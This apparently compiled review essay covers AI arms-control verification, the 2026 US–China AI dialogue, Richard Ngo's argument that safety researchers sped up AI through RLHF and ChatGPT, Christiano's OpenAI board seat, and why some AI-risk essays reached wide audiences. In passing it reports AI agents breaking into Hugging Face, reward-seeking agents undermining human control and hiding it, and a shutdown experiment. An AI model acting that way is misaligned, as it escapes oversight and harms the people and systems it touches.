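People who favour racing can point out that the United States and the Soviet Union built enormous arsenals even though both knew that a nuclear war would destroy them. Brundage and Werner answer that the two countries signed arms control agreements and set up hotlines while they competed. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. This history shows that rivals can verify limits, but it took them decades, and Brundage warns that the balance in AI could change within weeks or months.

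Voluntary restraint has a worse record. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union joined a treaty banning them in 1972 while secretly expanding its own programme. The case is strong evidence against relying on promises, but much weaker evidence against an agreement with auditors in every data centre, because the treaty had no inspections.

But AI is harder to inspect than missiles. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two more contributors to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, say that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Military and civilian systems are often identical, so inspectors would have to look into a country's military and economic secrets. Vaynman and Volpe instead propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisable, for example through special hardware or watermarks. Companies might join to win government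 contracts. The cartel could reduce confusion in a crisis, but it wouldn't stop anyone from building AGI. Plan A counts chips whatever their purpose, so it doesn't need to distinguish military from civilian AI, but its auditors would still enter data centres that do military work.

The equipment needed for verification isn't ready yet. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that government and industry form a consortium to develop prototypes and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. So critics who call verification weak are right for now, but the research needed to fix this would cost very little compared with what companies spend on AI.

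Even good inspections might not keep the peace. Some people have proposed an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In June 2025, Brundage wrote that events in Iran showed why an "IAEA for AI" wouldn't be enough to prevent international crises. Israel had begun bombing Iran's nuclear sites five days earlier, although the IAEA had been inspecting the country for years. Inspectors can report what they find, but they can't make a government comply, stop its enemies from attacking, or hold an agreement together. The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018 even though inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to it.

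Brundage describes the danger that a state attacks because it thinks its rival is about to gain an overwhelming AI capability. An inspector's report could calm that fear by showing that the rival is further behind than expected, or it could confirm the fear. An inspection agency would therefore need governments to agree on what happens after a report that confirms it.

### The US–China dialogue

Chinese and American officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Days later, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would hold its next exchange by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) and Berkowitz's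 *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the next summit, Bessent said the two countries should use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. TVN24's *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* reports that Trump said he and Xi had also agreed to create some joint safety mechanisms, but it gives no details.

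The Chinese account is more general. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the state news agency Xinhua as saying that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the same day Trump said the United States opposed global AI regulation.

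Brundage and Werner deserve credit for predicting in early 2025, when many people thought it unlikely, that Trump's taste for deals might make cooperation on AI possible. The governments have accepted roughly what they said about hotlines. But the governments haven't announced limits on capability or any way to track computing power, which Brundage and Werner expected verification to require and which Plan A depends on. The military pledge is also hard to check from outside. An officer who approves an AI's recommendation in two seconds would count as "involved", and automated systems could start a flash war through many actions that are each too small to count as a major operation.

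Competition continues alongside the talks. Washington moved to limit rented computing power three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Their trade truce lasts until 10 January 2027.

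## Whether safety researchers sped up the technology they feared

Companies were racing to build AGI before governments took an interest, and Ngo thinks people who feared the technology did much to start that race. In his series *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that researchers who joined OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to make AI safe did much of the work that made it powerful and popular. Ngo worked at two of those companies and says he behaved no better than the people he criticises. The series' main instalment so far, "Pragmatism and Pessimization", appeared in August.

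Ngo uses two terms of his own. *Pragmatic alignment* means accepting arguments that building or backing AI will have good consequences, while almost never calling out people who misuse such arguments. Ngo thinks the field stopped asking whether a researcher who says "we need a stronger model to study safety" is right or simply wants to build a stronger model. *Pessimization* is the tendency to bring about the opposite of one's stated goal.

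Ngo isn't sure that speeding up AI was bad for the world, because he doubts that anyone, himself included, can reliably calculate this, but he is confident that people who tend to pessimize shouldn't have great power. One reader objected that the size of the harm should matter if the charge is that the field did great harm. Ngo replied that he was mainly accusing people of rationalising, which is a claim about motives. Motives are even harder to establish than effects, so his argument depends heavily on his account of the history.

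### From human feedback to ChatGPT

The story begins with *scalable oversight*, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. Around 2018, Christiano, Irving and Leike each had a proposal. As a first step, they worked on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people judge a model's outputs and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Ngo traces what followed in five steps:

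1. RLHF researchers moved from simple behaviours in toy environments to language models, and produced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions.
2. Meanwhile Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed to build GPT-2 and GPT-3, partly on the grounds that safety research needed models people could talk to about human values. GPT-3's training grew to 10,000 high-end chips.
3. In 2021 OpenAI's John Schulman was working on WebGPT, which let a model browse the internet. Several safety researchers joined him, because a model that can look things up might be more honest.
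4. ChatGPT combined the methods of InstructGPT with much of WebGPT's code.
5. ChatGPT's success brought many billions of dollars into AI.

Some of these steps are much better documented than others.

| Claim | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| RLHF research led to InstructGPT | Published papers |
| Safety was a reason for building larger models | Amodei's and Irving's own words, in books by the journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby |
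| Safety was a reason for WebGPT | Ngo's memory, and that of a colleague who says he argued against this reason at the time |
| ChatGPT grew out of WebGPT | A researcher who told Ngo it was "WebGPT minus the Web", and Ngo's own understanding |
| Safety was a reason for launching ChatGPT | Almost nothing; Ngo doesn't remember and guesses that the team thought someone else would do it |
| ChatGPT caused the investment | Public spending figures, with the cause inferred from the timing |

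Ngo cites figures showing that AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and that five technology companies now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. These figures show how large the boom became, but they don't explain what started it.

His account of the other two companies weakens the excuse that someone else would have built ChatGPT anyway. DeepMind's leaders believed that AI needed something like a body, and the company paid little attention to GPT-1 or GPT-2. Then Irving arrived from OpenAI and argued that language already contains what people have learned from having bodies. In 2020, he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led work on Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper described building a general assistant so that researchers would have something to align.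 By 2022, safety-minded researchers were central to the chatbot projects at all three companies. If each group went ahead because it expected the others to, then its excuse depended on other safety-minded researchers who were making the same excuse.

Ngo has already corrected one part of his account. He had written that Amodei wouldn't hold back even the *scaling laws* paper, which showed how predictably language models improve with size and helped persuade academics that AGI was plausible. A reader pointed out that OpenAI had kept the paper back for about six months, and another had heard that Amodei opposed publishing it. Ngo admitted that he had inferred his claim from Amodei's position as senior author, and withdrew it. The error was small, but many of Ngo's judgements about people's motives rest on similar inferences.

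### The overhang argument

Some safety researchers had a reason to want faster progress: it could reduce the *overhang*, or unused room for improvement. If the world has plenty of chips but nobody knows how to use them well, AI could improve suddenly once somebody works it out, before anyone can respond. It might therefore be safer to use up the easy gains while systems are weak, so that progress is slower once they become dangerous.

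*What just happened?* quotes Christiano applying this argument to two kinds of work. He thought neglecting language model agents would create "dry tinder", because money would pour in once the rewards were obvious. He also thought that without RLHF, people would underestimate AI for longer and then react all at once. He would rather the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, since a company already spending $10 billion has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

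Ngo replies that the argument can excuse speeding up almost anything. Using up the easy gains in one area slows later progress only if another area then becomes the bottleneck. People tended to choose the area they wanted to work on and assume the bottleneck would be elsewhere. But safety advocates have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment, public understanding of AI and visas for AI researchers, and a few have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. If they speed up everything, no bottleneck will remain to slow later progress.

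Ngo gives an example from OpenAI, where Altman told him in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress in algorithms would help avoid a surplus of computing power. Ngo later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would add to the surplus. He concluded that Altman had lied about his motives, and he describes his earlier trust in Altman as a refusal to consider that possibility.

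One reader thought Ngo had attacked the wrong version of the argument. According to this reader, everyone agreed that early progress would bring dangerous AI sooner. The claimed benefit was that AI would improve more slowly once it was nearly dangerous, because the world would have fewer chips by then. This would give researchers and governments more months to study such systems, even if AI was already improving its own software.

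This version is coherent, but whether it holds depends on how much an early launch increases the supply of chips. Suppose, with invented numbers, that computing power doubles every year without ChatGPT and triples every year with it, and that dangerous AI arrives four years after the launch. Computing power has then grown 81-fold. If dangerous AI would otherwise have taken seven years, computing power would have grown 128-fold by the time it arrived, so the launch left less room for a sudden leap. If it would otherwise have taken six years, computing power would have grown only 64-fold, so the launch made dangerous AI arrive two years sooner and with more chips available.

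Even some people who sympathised with the argument now think it was weak. One reader who had found it "extremely convincing" now thinks that delaying the boom by four years wouldn't have made it much faster. Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team and defends much of the work Ngo criticises, called the overhang arguments "bad or half-baked in retrospect".

### How much RLHF mattered

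In 2023, Christiano defended his RLHF work partly by arguing that it had little to do with ChatGPT's impact. He thought the impact would have been very similar if OpenAI had used *supervised learning*, in which a model imitates good conversations. If he is right, RLHF research may not be to blame for the boom, even if ChatGPT set it off.

Ngo responds by citing an OpenAI finding that people preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from a GPT-3 model with 175 billion. Ngo says the larger model had been through supervised training. His argument depends on this, because beating GPT-3 without it would show only that some kind of extra training helps.

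Beth Barnes of METR pointed out that the result probably makes InstructGPT look better than it is, since OpenAI had trained it to please people doing the same kind of judging. Ngo at first said this didn't change much. When a reader pressed him, he conceded that it could bring the hundredfold advantage "a long way down".

Ngo has other evidence. He says Microsoft released Sydney, its Bing chatbot, without RLHF, and Sydney gave some alarming answers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said of his company's work, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Christiano therefore probably underestimates how much RLHF helped ChatGPT. But a less agreeable chatbot might also have amazed people and attracted investors, so this evidence doesn't show how much of the boom depended on RLHF.

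A separate question is whether the researchers could have known better. A reader recalled that Yudkowsky, who rarely praises AI companies, had liked a follow-up paper in which OpenAI used RLHF to train models to summarise text. The team foresaw that pushing a model too hard towards human approval would make it worse, and measured when this happened. Ngo said this moved him slightly towards thinking the work was a reasonable bet that turned out badly.

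Ngo thinks money, prestige and closeness to power distorted people's reasoning. Jacob Hilton, one of the safety researchers on WebGPT, is a harder case for this theory. Before ChatGPT came out, he published a partial defence of OpenAI, which Ngo counts among the few public discussions of whether the field was too soft on AI companies. But Hilton and Christiano both left OpenAI for the Alignment Research Center, a small and much less prestigious organization. Ngo answered that a few years at a lab bring most of the benefits, so leaving afterwards fits his theory. That may be true, but if both staying and leaving fit the theory, neither is evidence for it.

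### Replies from people in the field

Marks gave the fullest defence of the work itself in his reply to Ngo. He said he would have made the same choices as Christiano, and that he should change course if those choices had made things worse, but he wasn't convinced they had. He argued that researchers need to study a simple method before a complicated one, because otherwise they can't tell whether the complicated one adds anything. Progress on alignment will also nearly always make AI easier to sell, since many of the faults that annoy customers are alignment faults. Evidence that safety work sped up AI is therefore not enough to show that the work was a mistake.

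He also listed ways the present could be worse. Today's models could do a lot of damage but mostly don't. They write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor, and they can help with tasks that no computer can grade, including investigations of other AI systems. Marks thinks much of this came from the decision to build AI from language models. Ngo agreed that many things had gone better than expected, but attributed most of it to luck.

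Marks compared some safety researchers to engineers who make weapons more accurate to spare civilians, knowing that this will also help their army fight. Ngo liked the analogy and extended it to a case where the accurate weapons attract hundreds of billions in new military spending and working on them becomes the normal career for people who oppose war. He thinks the peace movement in that case could no longer tell its sincere members from the others.

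Other readers doubted that safety researchers had as much power as Ngo assumes. One listed OpenAI's internal battles and counted only two victories for the safety side: Musk's departure and the campaign that stopped OpenAI from becoming a fully for-profit company. The safety side's attempt to remove Altman failed, and OpenAI later closed its superalignment team. This reader thought a braver stand would have failed without strong outside pressure. Ngo replies that he isn't trying to move the whole field. He hopes that a few people who reason honestly and turn down prestigious jobs could build a new movement, as a small group of early writers on AI risk once did.

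Another reader thought this would make the field turn inwards just as governments were becoming ready to act. They wanted safety advocates to work with people who have money and power, for example by helping insurers price AI risks and by learning from nuclear regulators. The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because regulators also need experts who will say unwelcome things about the companies they know.

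Jan Kulveit described a retreat in early 2023 where his research group in Prague discussed how to make language models better agents, for instance by giving them space to write down their thoughts. The group kept these ideas to itself and worked on theory. It got no credit for this and struggled to keep staff and raise money, though its funding has since improved. AI companies soon found the same ideas anyway. The episode supports Ngo's complaint that the field rewards the wrong things, but it also suggests that one small group can delay very little by keeping its ideas private.

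### What would have shown that progress was not sped up

Nobody can rerun the last decade without the safety researchers. The best evidence against Ngo would be a popular chatbot that a team with no interest in safety had built at about the same time, without using the safety researchers' published work. Ngo's critics say Google Brain, Facebook and Nvidia would have carried on regardless. They probably would have, but this doesn't show that one of them would have launched something like ChatGPT by 2023.

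Spending on AI rose enormously after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, so Ngo's claim passes a second test. If spending had stayed on its old path, the launch would have mattered little, whoever was responsible for it.

Anthropic's early chatbot is evidence for both sides. Amodei has said that the company had a usable Claude before ChatGPT came out and held it back for fear of accelerating the race. Two companies had usable chatbots at nearly the same time, which suggests that OpenAI brought the boom forward by months. But Anthropic's founders had come from OpenAI and used many of the same methods, so the two efforts weren't independent. Anthropic's decision to wait also shows that a company could choose not to launch.

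The labs could narrow the uncertainty by publishing their forecasts from the time. If OpenAI's staff recorded in 2021 or 2022 when they expected a competitor to release a similar product, outsiders could compare those forecasts with what competitors had built. For now, there are only guesses, such as one Ngo critic's estimate that the whole field sped up AI progress by no more than two to four years. That is a large concession, given that Christiano thinks superintelligence could be a year away.

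Safety researchers therefore probably sped AI up, perhaps by a year or more. That doesn't settle whether they made it more dangerous, because without them fewer people inside the companies would know how to look for deception in a model, and chief executives might not have issued any public warnings. Little of Ngo's evidence concerns these benefits. Irving has written that safety work in labs improves safety and also speeds up AI. He still thinks the arguments for doing it are often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

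### Christiano joins OpenAI's board

In September 2026, Christiano returned to OpenAI to help supervise it. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, appointed him to its board and its Safety and Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the foundation says he is only a non-voting observer there. He remains a senior adviser at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he now stays out of model evaluations and anything that concerns OpenAI.

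Christiano said he joined OpenAI because he thought the danger was close. He put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He thought recent incidents showed that training agents to seek reward could lead them to undermine human control and conceal it. He also thought that if AI took over AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than all the years since 2017, when researchers introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. He believed OpenAI could significantly reduce the risk by slowing down where necessary, sharing evidence and working towards common standards. He said he was neither endorsing nor criticising the company's safety practices by joining, and that the public should judge it by behaviour outsiders can verify.

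Ngo said he was sad and disappointed. He wrote that ties to OpenAI had led safety researchers, including Christiano and himself, to act with low integrity. He took the appointment as a commitment not to speak frankly about AI companies. He also gave up his membership of Constellation, a shared workplace for AI safety researchers, because he thinks Christiano's outlook has shaped its strategy more than anyone else's. One reader doubted that Christiano had so much influence, since he had largely stopped posting after joining the government. The reader also thought it sensible for some people to advise powerful institutions quietly while others stay independent and speak out.

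The main argument for taking the seat is that it comes with real powers. Under OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general, the committee can require safety measures and halt a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The foundation can also replace the company's directors. An expert on the committee can ask whether OpenAI ran its monitoring tools on a particular test, a question that nobody acted on before the Hugging Face break-in. Another argument is that if Christiano had refused, the seat might have gone to someone less worried. This is a version of "someone else will do it", which Ngo has learned to distrust, but it's stronger here because the board seat would exist whether or not Christiano filled it.

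The main counterargument is historical. The nonprofit's board used its greatest power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Toner (2023), one of the directors, wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company and had nothing to do with slowing its work. Much of the staff backed Altman, he returned, and she resigned. The next spring she accused him of repeated dishonesty (Hetzner, 2024). A board's legal powers are evidently much less effective when employees side with the chief executive. The committee may find its power easier to use, because delaying one model is a far smaller step than dismissing Altman. But he and eight others sat on both boards when Christiano joined, so most of the foundation's directors are supervising themselves.

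The committee's clearest power, to stop a release, also comes late, since Christiano most fears AI research that would run inside the company before any release. The power to require safety measures might cover such research, but the agreement doesn't say so as plainly.

Critics also asked whether Christiano would speak up if the company ignored him. He had signed OpenAI's standard non-disparagement agreement after leaving in 2021, but didn't mention this publicly until someone asked him. He said he no longer has any shares in the company, so he wouldn't lose money by criticising it. One reader who had worried about his silence found his full explanation reasonable.

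Christiano has kept warning about the danger, as his lectures two months after joining showed. This is only partial evidence against Ngo's prediction, because warning about the industry is easier than telling the public that your own company has overruled you. A better test would be a dispute in which the committee wants to block a model that OpenAI's executives want to release. Christiano's seat would have been worth taking if OpenAI held the model back, or if he resigned and explained why. Ngo would have been right if the company released the model and Christiano stayed silent.

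## Why some essays reached wide audiences and others did not

Christiano's seat on OpenAI's safety committee may let him change what the company does even if nobody outside it reads his future writing. Most of the other authors depend on readers, and some have found far more than others. *Reach* is how many people come across a piece of writing, and *influence* is its effect on people's decisions.

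### What audience figures count

A like on Substack shows that a reader approved of a post, but most readers don't click the button. By November 2026, Kokotajlo's newsletter at the AI Futures Project had more than 29,000 subscribers, but in March two of the project's policy posts had only 63 and 78 likes. Points on the forum LessWrong come from members' votes. Established members' votes count for more, and votes against a post lower its score, so a score of 99 doesn't mean that 99 people liked the post. Press coverage shows what editors think their readers want. Citations are the closest of these measures to influence because they show that another writer has used the piece, but people also cite pieces to criticize them.

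Website visits are the easiest figure to misread. A few weeks after publishing AI 2027, the AI Futures Project reported in *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* that almost a million people had visited the scenario's page. Similarweb (2025) estimated that the average visit that October lasted 2 minutes 45 seconds and that about half of visitors left after one page. LessWrong lists the scenario as a 41-minute read, so the average visit was long enough to read about a fifteenth of it. Early visitors may have stayed longer, and some people will have downloaded the text or listened to it instead. But Rodriguez and Cox (2026) probably overstate the scenario's readership when they describe it as "read by millions". Millions may well have watched it, since 80,000 Hours, the organisation behind their podcast, says that video versions have had millions of views.

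| Piece | Author | Published | Audience | When counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, website | AI Futures Project | April 2025 | Almost 1 million visitors | First few weeks |
| *AI 2027*, forum version | Kokotajlo and co-authors | April 2025 | 657 points | By March 2026 |
| "Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical" | Kokotajlo | April 2025 | 139 points | By March 2026 |
| "Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking" | Ngo | March 2025 | 99 points | October 2025 |
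| *AI 2040*, launch post | AI Futures Project | July 2026 | 200 likes | November 2026 |
| Update to a model of AI timelines | AI Futures Project | December 2025 | 178 likes | March 2026 |
| "Some Very Important Things" | Brundage | February 2025 | 47 likes | June 2025 |
| "The Real Lesson of DeepSeek's R1" | Brundage | February 2025 | 46 likes | June 2025 |
| "Iran and the opportunities and limits of an 'IAEA for AI'" | Brundage | June 2025 | 11 likes | June 2025 |
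| "America First Meets Safety First", link to the article | Brundage | April 2025 | 6 likes | June 2025 |

*Situational Awareness* doesn't seem to have a comparable public count, but it is clearly famous. Aschenbrenner launched it with an interview of more than four hours on Patel's podcast, and Ivanka Trump recommended it to her followers that September.

On LessWrong, AI 2027 scored less than seven times as many points as Ngo's talk, which is a clear lead but not an astonishing one. AI 2027 was exceptional mostly for its reach outside the community that already read these authors, so the main question is why it spread beyond that community.

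All of these writers had worked at OpenAI, so that background can't explain why some of their essays reached more readers than others. Comparing essays by the same person also removes differences in reputation and writing ability, though the author's fame may still have changed over time.

### Brundage's departure and his later essays

Brundage's departure post made the news within a day. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, noted that the post did not openly criticize OpenAI. Altman had commented on a draft, and OpenAI had offered Brundage funding, computing credits and early access to models for his future work. Brundage hadn't decided whether to accept, because accepting might reduce his independence or appear to.

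Brundage's resignation was very friendly, but Meyer grouped it with other departures over safety and with a former colleague's accusation that OpenAI had broken copyright law. Meyer also speculated that Brundage left partly because OpenAI had given some of his work to newly hired executives. Brundage's plans and his conclusion that nobody is ready for AGI appear near the end of the article. The press was evidently interested in conflict at OpenAI and reported his ideas mostly because he was leaving.

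Posts in Brundage's newsletter that responded to news got only slightly more likes on average than the others. By late June 2025, 11 posts in the archive showed likes, from 6 to 47 each. The four that responded to news averaged 28, and the other seven averaged 24. Among those four, the posts on a speech by Vice President JD Vance and on DeepSeek's new model had 46 likes each, while those on a draft of the EU's code of practice and on the Israeli attack on Iran had 10 and 11.

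The Iran post was only eight days old when likes were counted, so it might have gained more later. But an essay on standards, incentives and evidence that wasn't tied to a news event had 13 likes after seven days. Brundage's most popular post, with 47 likes, listed five jobs he hoped other people would do. Responding to the news wasn't enough by itself, but it helped when the news was about AI and his subscribers were already talking about it.

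The six likes for "America First Meets Safety First" are almost no indication of how widely the article was read, because they were for a post that only announced it. The article itself appeared elsewhere. His comments on the EU code were meant for the few experts drafting it, who mattered far more than subscribers and were unlikely to show their agreement by liking the post.

### Adler on ChatGPT and on China

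Adler's study of the Brooks conversation involved a sympathetic victim, a famous product and a company that had answered pleas for help with generic messages. The New York Times had already told Brooks's story, so journalists could treat the study as a follow-up. Adler also gave TechCrunch an interview, and Landymore's article focused on Adler's reaction, with a headline that described a "Former OpenAI Employee Horrified" by the product. Adler's China essay, on what happens if the United States builds AGI first, had none of these advantages. It prompted a discussion on LessWrong but seems to have attracted little press.

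Two of his other pieces also attracted attention, though neither focused on one real person's ordeal. Journalists covered his shutdown experiment, in which the people in danger were imaginary divers and diabetics. Other outlets reprinted or reported his newspaper essay on erotica and mental health, which mentioned struggling users. All three pieces that attracted attention concerned ChatGPT, but only the Brooks study had a real, named victim. The victim probably made that study more moving, but the company seems to have mattered more in attracting attention.

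This also explains why insider status helps some essays more than others. A former OpenAI employee's criticism of OpenAI is news because the writer seems to know something that readers don't, while the same person's view of China is an opinion on a subject where generals, diplomats and China scholars have better credentials.

Adler must have reached more readers through the New York Times than he could have through his newsletter. But the Brooks study got press coverage even though he published it himself. Nobody can tell how the China essay would have done in the Times.

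### Kokotajlo's dated stories

Kokotajlo's forum page offers the best comparison of formats. The 20 posts it lists from late 2022 to June 2025 have a median of 60 points, while AI 2027 has 657. Fifteen days after AI 2027 appeared, he posted a six-minute argument against developing AGI in secret, which is also a central danger in the scenario. That post scored 139.

Kokotajlo had already written a popular scenario with dates in it before AI 2027. In an introduction reposted to the Effective Altruism Forum, he calls "What 2026 Looks Like", from 2021, his most popular blog post up to then. He wrote it before he worked at OpenAI, so neither insider status nor a fight with the company can explain its popularity. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander, a co-author of the new scenario, presented the old one as proof that Kokotajlo could forecast. He wrote that, apart from some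 errors, it read like a reasonable history of the years that followed. This track record, which most first-time forecasters lack, gave readers a reason to take a strange story seriously.

Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) attributes part of the excitement about AI 2027 to Kokotajlo's willingness to give up $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI. That certainly made him a better interview guest, and his quarrel with OpenAI made his name known, but his ordinary posts did not become hits. The four others he put on LessWrong between leaving OpenAI and publishing AI 2027 scored between 36 and 183 points.

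Kokotajlo also had a lot of help. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging and introduced it to his own large readership. The two appeared on Patel's podcast, and 166,000 people had watched that interview within weeks. Kokotajlo went on the New York Times' technology podcast and the conservative Glenn Beck's show, and members of the team spoke at Harvard and OpenAI. By 15 April, twelve days after publication, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) were discussing the text on a podcast from Lawfare, a site read by national security lawyers.

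The team also encouraged critics to respond by offering bets to sceptics and prizes for the best alternative scenarios. A prediction about next March is much easier to argue with than a claim that society is unprepared. One man bet $100 that AI wouldn't reach the scenario's "superhuman coder" stage by the end of 2028. Another writer, Yitzi, produced a rival timeline in which a market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protests delay everything. A page-by-page video summary by someone outside the team drew 575 comments.

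The dates also had a drawback. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) said they aimed for predictive accuracy in *AI 2027*. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. When the team then moved its forecasts into the 2030s, the news media covered the change. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, relaying the Guardian's report, told Romanian readers that the end would come later than expected. It also quoted Gary Marcus, who had dismissed the scenario as a work of fiction. Journalists can therefore write about a dated forecast both when it is published and when it is revised, but the second article may damage the author's reputation.

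### The sequel

Like AI 2027, AI 2040 is a scenario with dated events, published on its own website and promoted by Astral Codex Ten. It is mostly by the same team, though Scott Alexander wrote some of the text without being listed as an author this time. The important difference is that AI 2040 describes what governments should do and ends well.

Axios, Semafor, the Washington Post and outlets in Hungary and Croatia covered the essay, and Kokotajlo discussed it on popular podcasts. Its launch post received 200 likes, compared with 178 by March for the AI Futures Project's timelines update and well under 100 for each of the project's shorter policy posts. This suggests that a story helps a policy proposal, although the team also spent a year on this one and promoted it much harder. The timelines update did nearly as well with dates but no story, so some readers may mainly want to know when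 AGI is coming.

It is unclear whether AI 2040 reached fewer people than AI 2027, because the team doesn't seem to have published a visitor count for it. But journalists usually introduce AI 2040 as new work by the AI 2027 team, so the first scenario is still better known.

Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* offers two possible reasons the sequel might reach fewer readers than the original: the report is "not light reading", and its happy ending reads a bit like a fairy tale. The reviewer still wondered whether optimism would persuade people better than fear. Kokotajlo answered that he was aiming for careful analysis, not persuasion, and hoped that "more savvy people" would turn it into something inspiring.

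In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi expects that most people who discuss the plan will never read it and will reduce it to a few sentences about measures such as slowing down, making a deal with China and monitoring computing power. AI 2027 loses less when summarized, because "AI companies race, and the machines kill us" is a complete story. A list of policies makes people ask how each one would work, and Plan A's answers are in its 17 supplements.

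Timing may also have mattered. The team published AI 2040 on 9 July 2026, two days before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The disclosures later that month could have sent worried readers to the plan or pushed it out of the news.

### Research on sharing and stories

Experiments and larger datasets can show whether these explanations are plausible. In *What Makes Online Content Viral?*, Berger and Milkman (2012) tracked nearly 7,000 New York Times articles over three months and found that about a fifth made the newspaper's most e-mailed list. An article one standard deviation above average in the anger it aroused (roughly the top sixth) was about a third more likely to make the list. For awe, the increase was about 30%. Articles that aroused anxiety were also more likely to make the list, and sad articles were less likely. In a follow-up experiment, people were more willing to share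 a story about an airline damaging a guitar when they read an angrier version, though both versions named the airline.

AI 2027 inspires a lot of awe and anxiety, and Adler's account of OpenAI's replies to Brooks makes people angry, while "Standards, Incentives, and Evidence" does neither. Practical usefulness also increased sharing, which fits the success of Brundage's list of jobs. But these effects are too modest to turn a specialist essay into one with a million visitors. An increase of a third, for example, raises 20% to only about 27%.

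Imitation and luck can create much bigger gaps. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006), more than 14,000 people could download songs by unknown bands. Some knew nothing about other people's choices, while the rest were split into eight groups and could see how often their own group had downloaded each song. Seeing the counts made the hits bigger, and different groups produced different hits. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could do well or badly. AI 2027 may similarly have been good enough to succeed and then lucky in who noticed it first, but it was released only once, so nobody can tell how much luck mattered.

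The research on victims measures how much people give, not whether they share what they read. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) gave people $5 and asked them to donate to fight hunger in Africa. Those who read about one seven-year-old girl gave $2.38 on average, and those who read statistics about millions of people gave $1.14. This makes it plausible that Brooks's story moved readers more than OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania.

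Stories can also change beliefs, but usually not by much. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, had students read about a psychiatric patient who kills a girl in a shopping mall. The more absorbed the readers were, the more their beliefs matched the story, though people who already share a story's outlook may also find it more absorbing. Whether the researchers labelled the story fact or fiction made little difference. If that holds for AI, calling AI 2027 fiction won't do much to weaken its effect. A meta-analysis of experiments by Braddock and Dillard (2016) found a correlation of about 0.17 between reading a story and agreeing with its message, which means that reading the story accounted for only about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs.

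### Testing the explanations

| Explanation | Evidence from the same authors | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A news event | Brundage's departure made the news, but his essays on current events did only slightly better than the rest | Unclear |
| Conflict with a named company | Adler's ChatGPT pieces drew the press, and reporters looked for a conflict even in Brundage's friendly exit | Supported for press coverage |
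| A dated story | Kokotajlo had his two biggest successes with this format, four years apart | Supported |
| A human victim | The press covered Adler's ChatGPT work with and without one | Unclear |
| Place of publication | Adler's newspaper essay did well, but so did a study he published himself; both big scenarios had their own websites | Unclear |
| Promotion and a well-known co-author | Kokotajlo's earlier scenario was popular on a forum; the one with Alexander and a media tour reached the public | Supported |
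| Length, as an obstacle | Kokotajlo's two longest listed posts, at 41 and 51 minutes, have his two highest scores | Contradicted |
| Assumed knowledge, as an obstacle | AI 2040 demands more of readers than AI 2027, but it also differs in message, timing and authorship | Unclear |

There is very little evidence for these verdicts, because eight explanations that can each be present or absent make 256 possible combinations, and there are only about a dozen pieces to compare. The explanations also tend to occur together. Kokotajlo wrote a dated story, recruited a famous co-author and went on a media tour at the same time, so it's impossible to tell how much each contributed. Even the verdict on length applies only to forum readers, who like long posts more than most people do, though the 165-page *Situational Awareness* suggests that a long piece can become famous elsewhere too.

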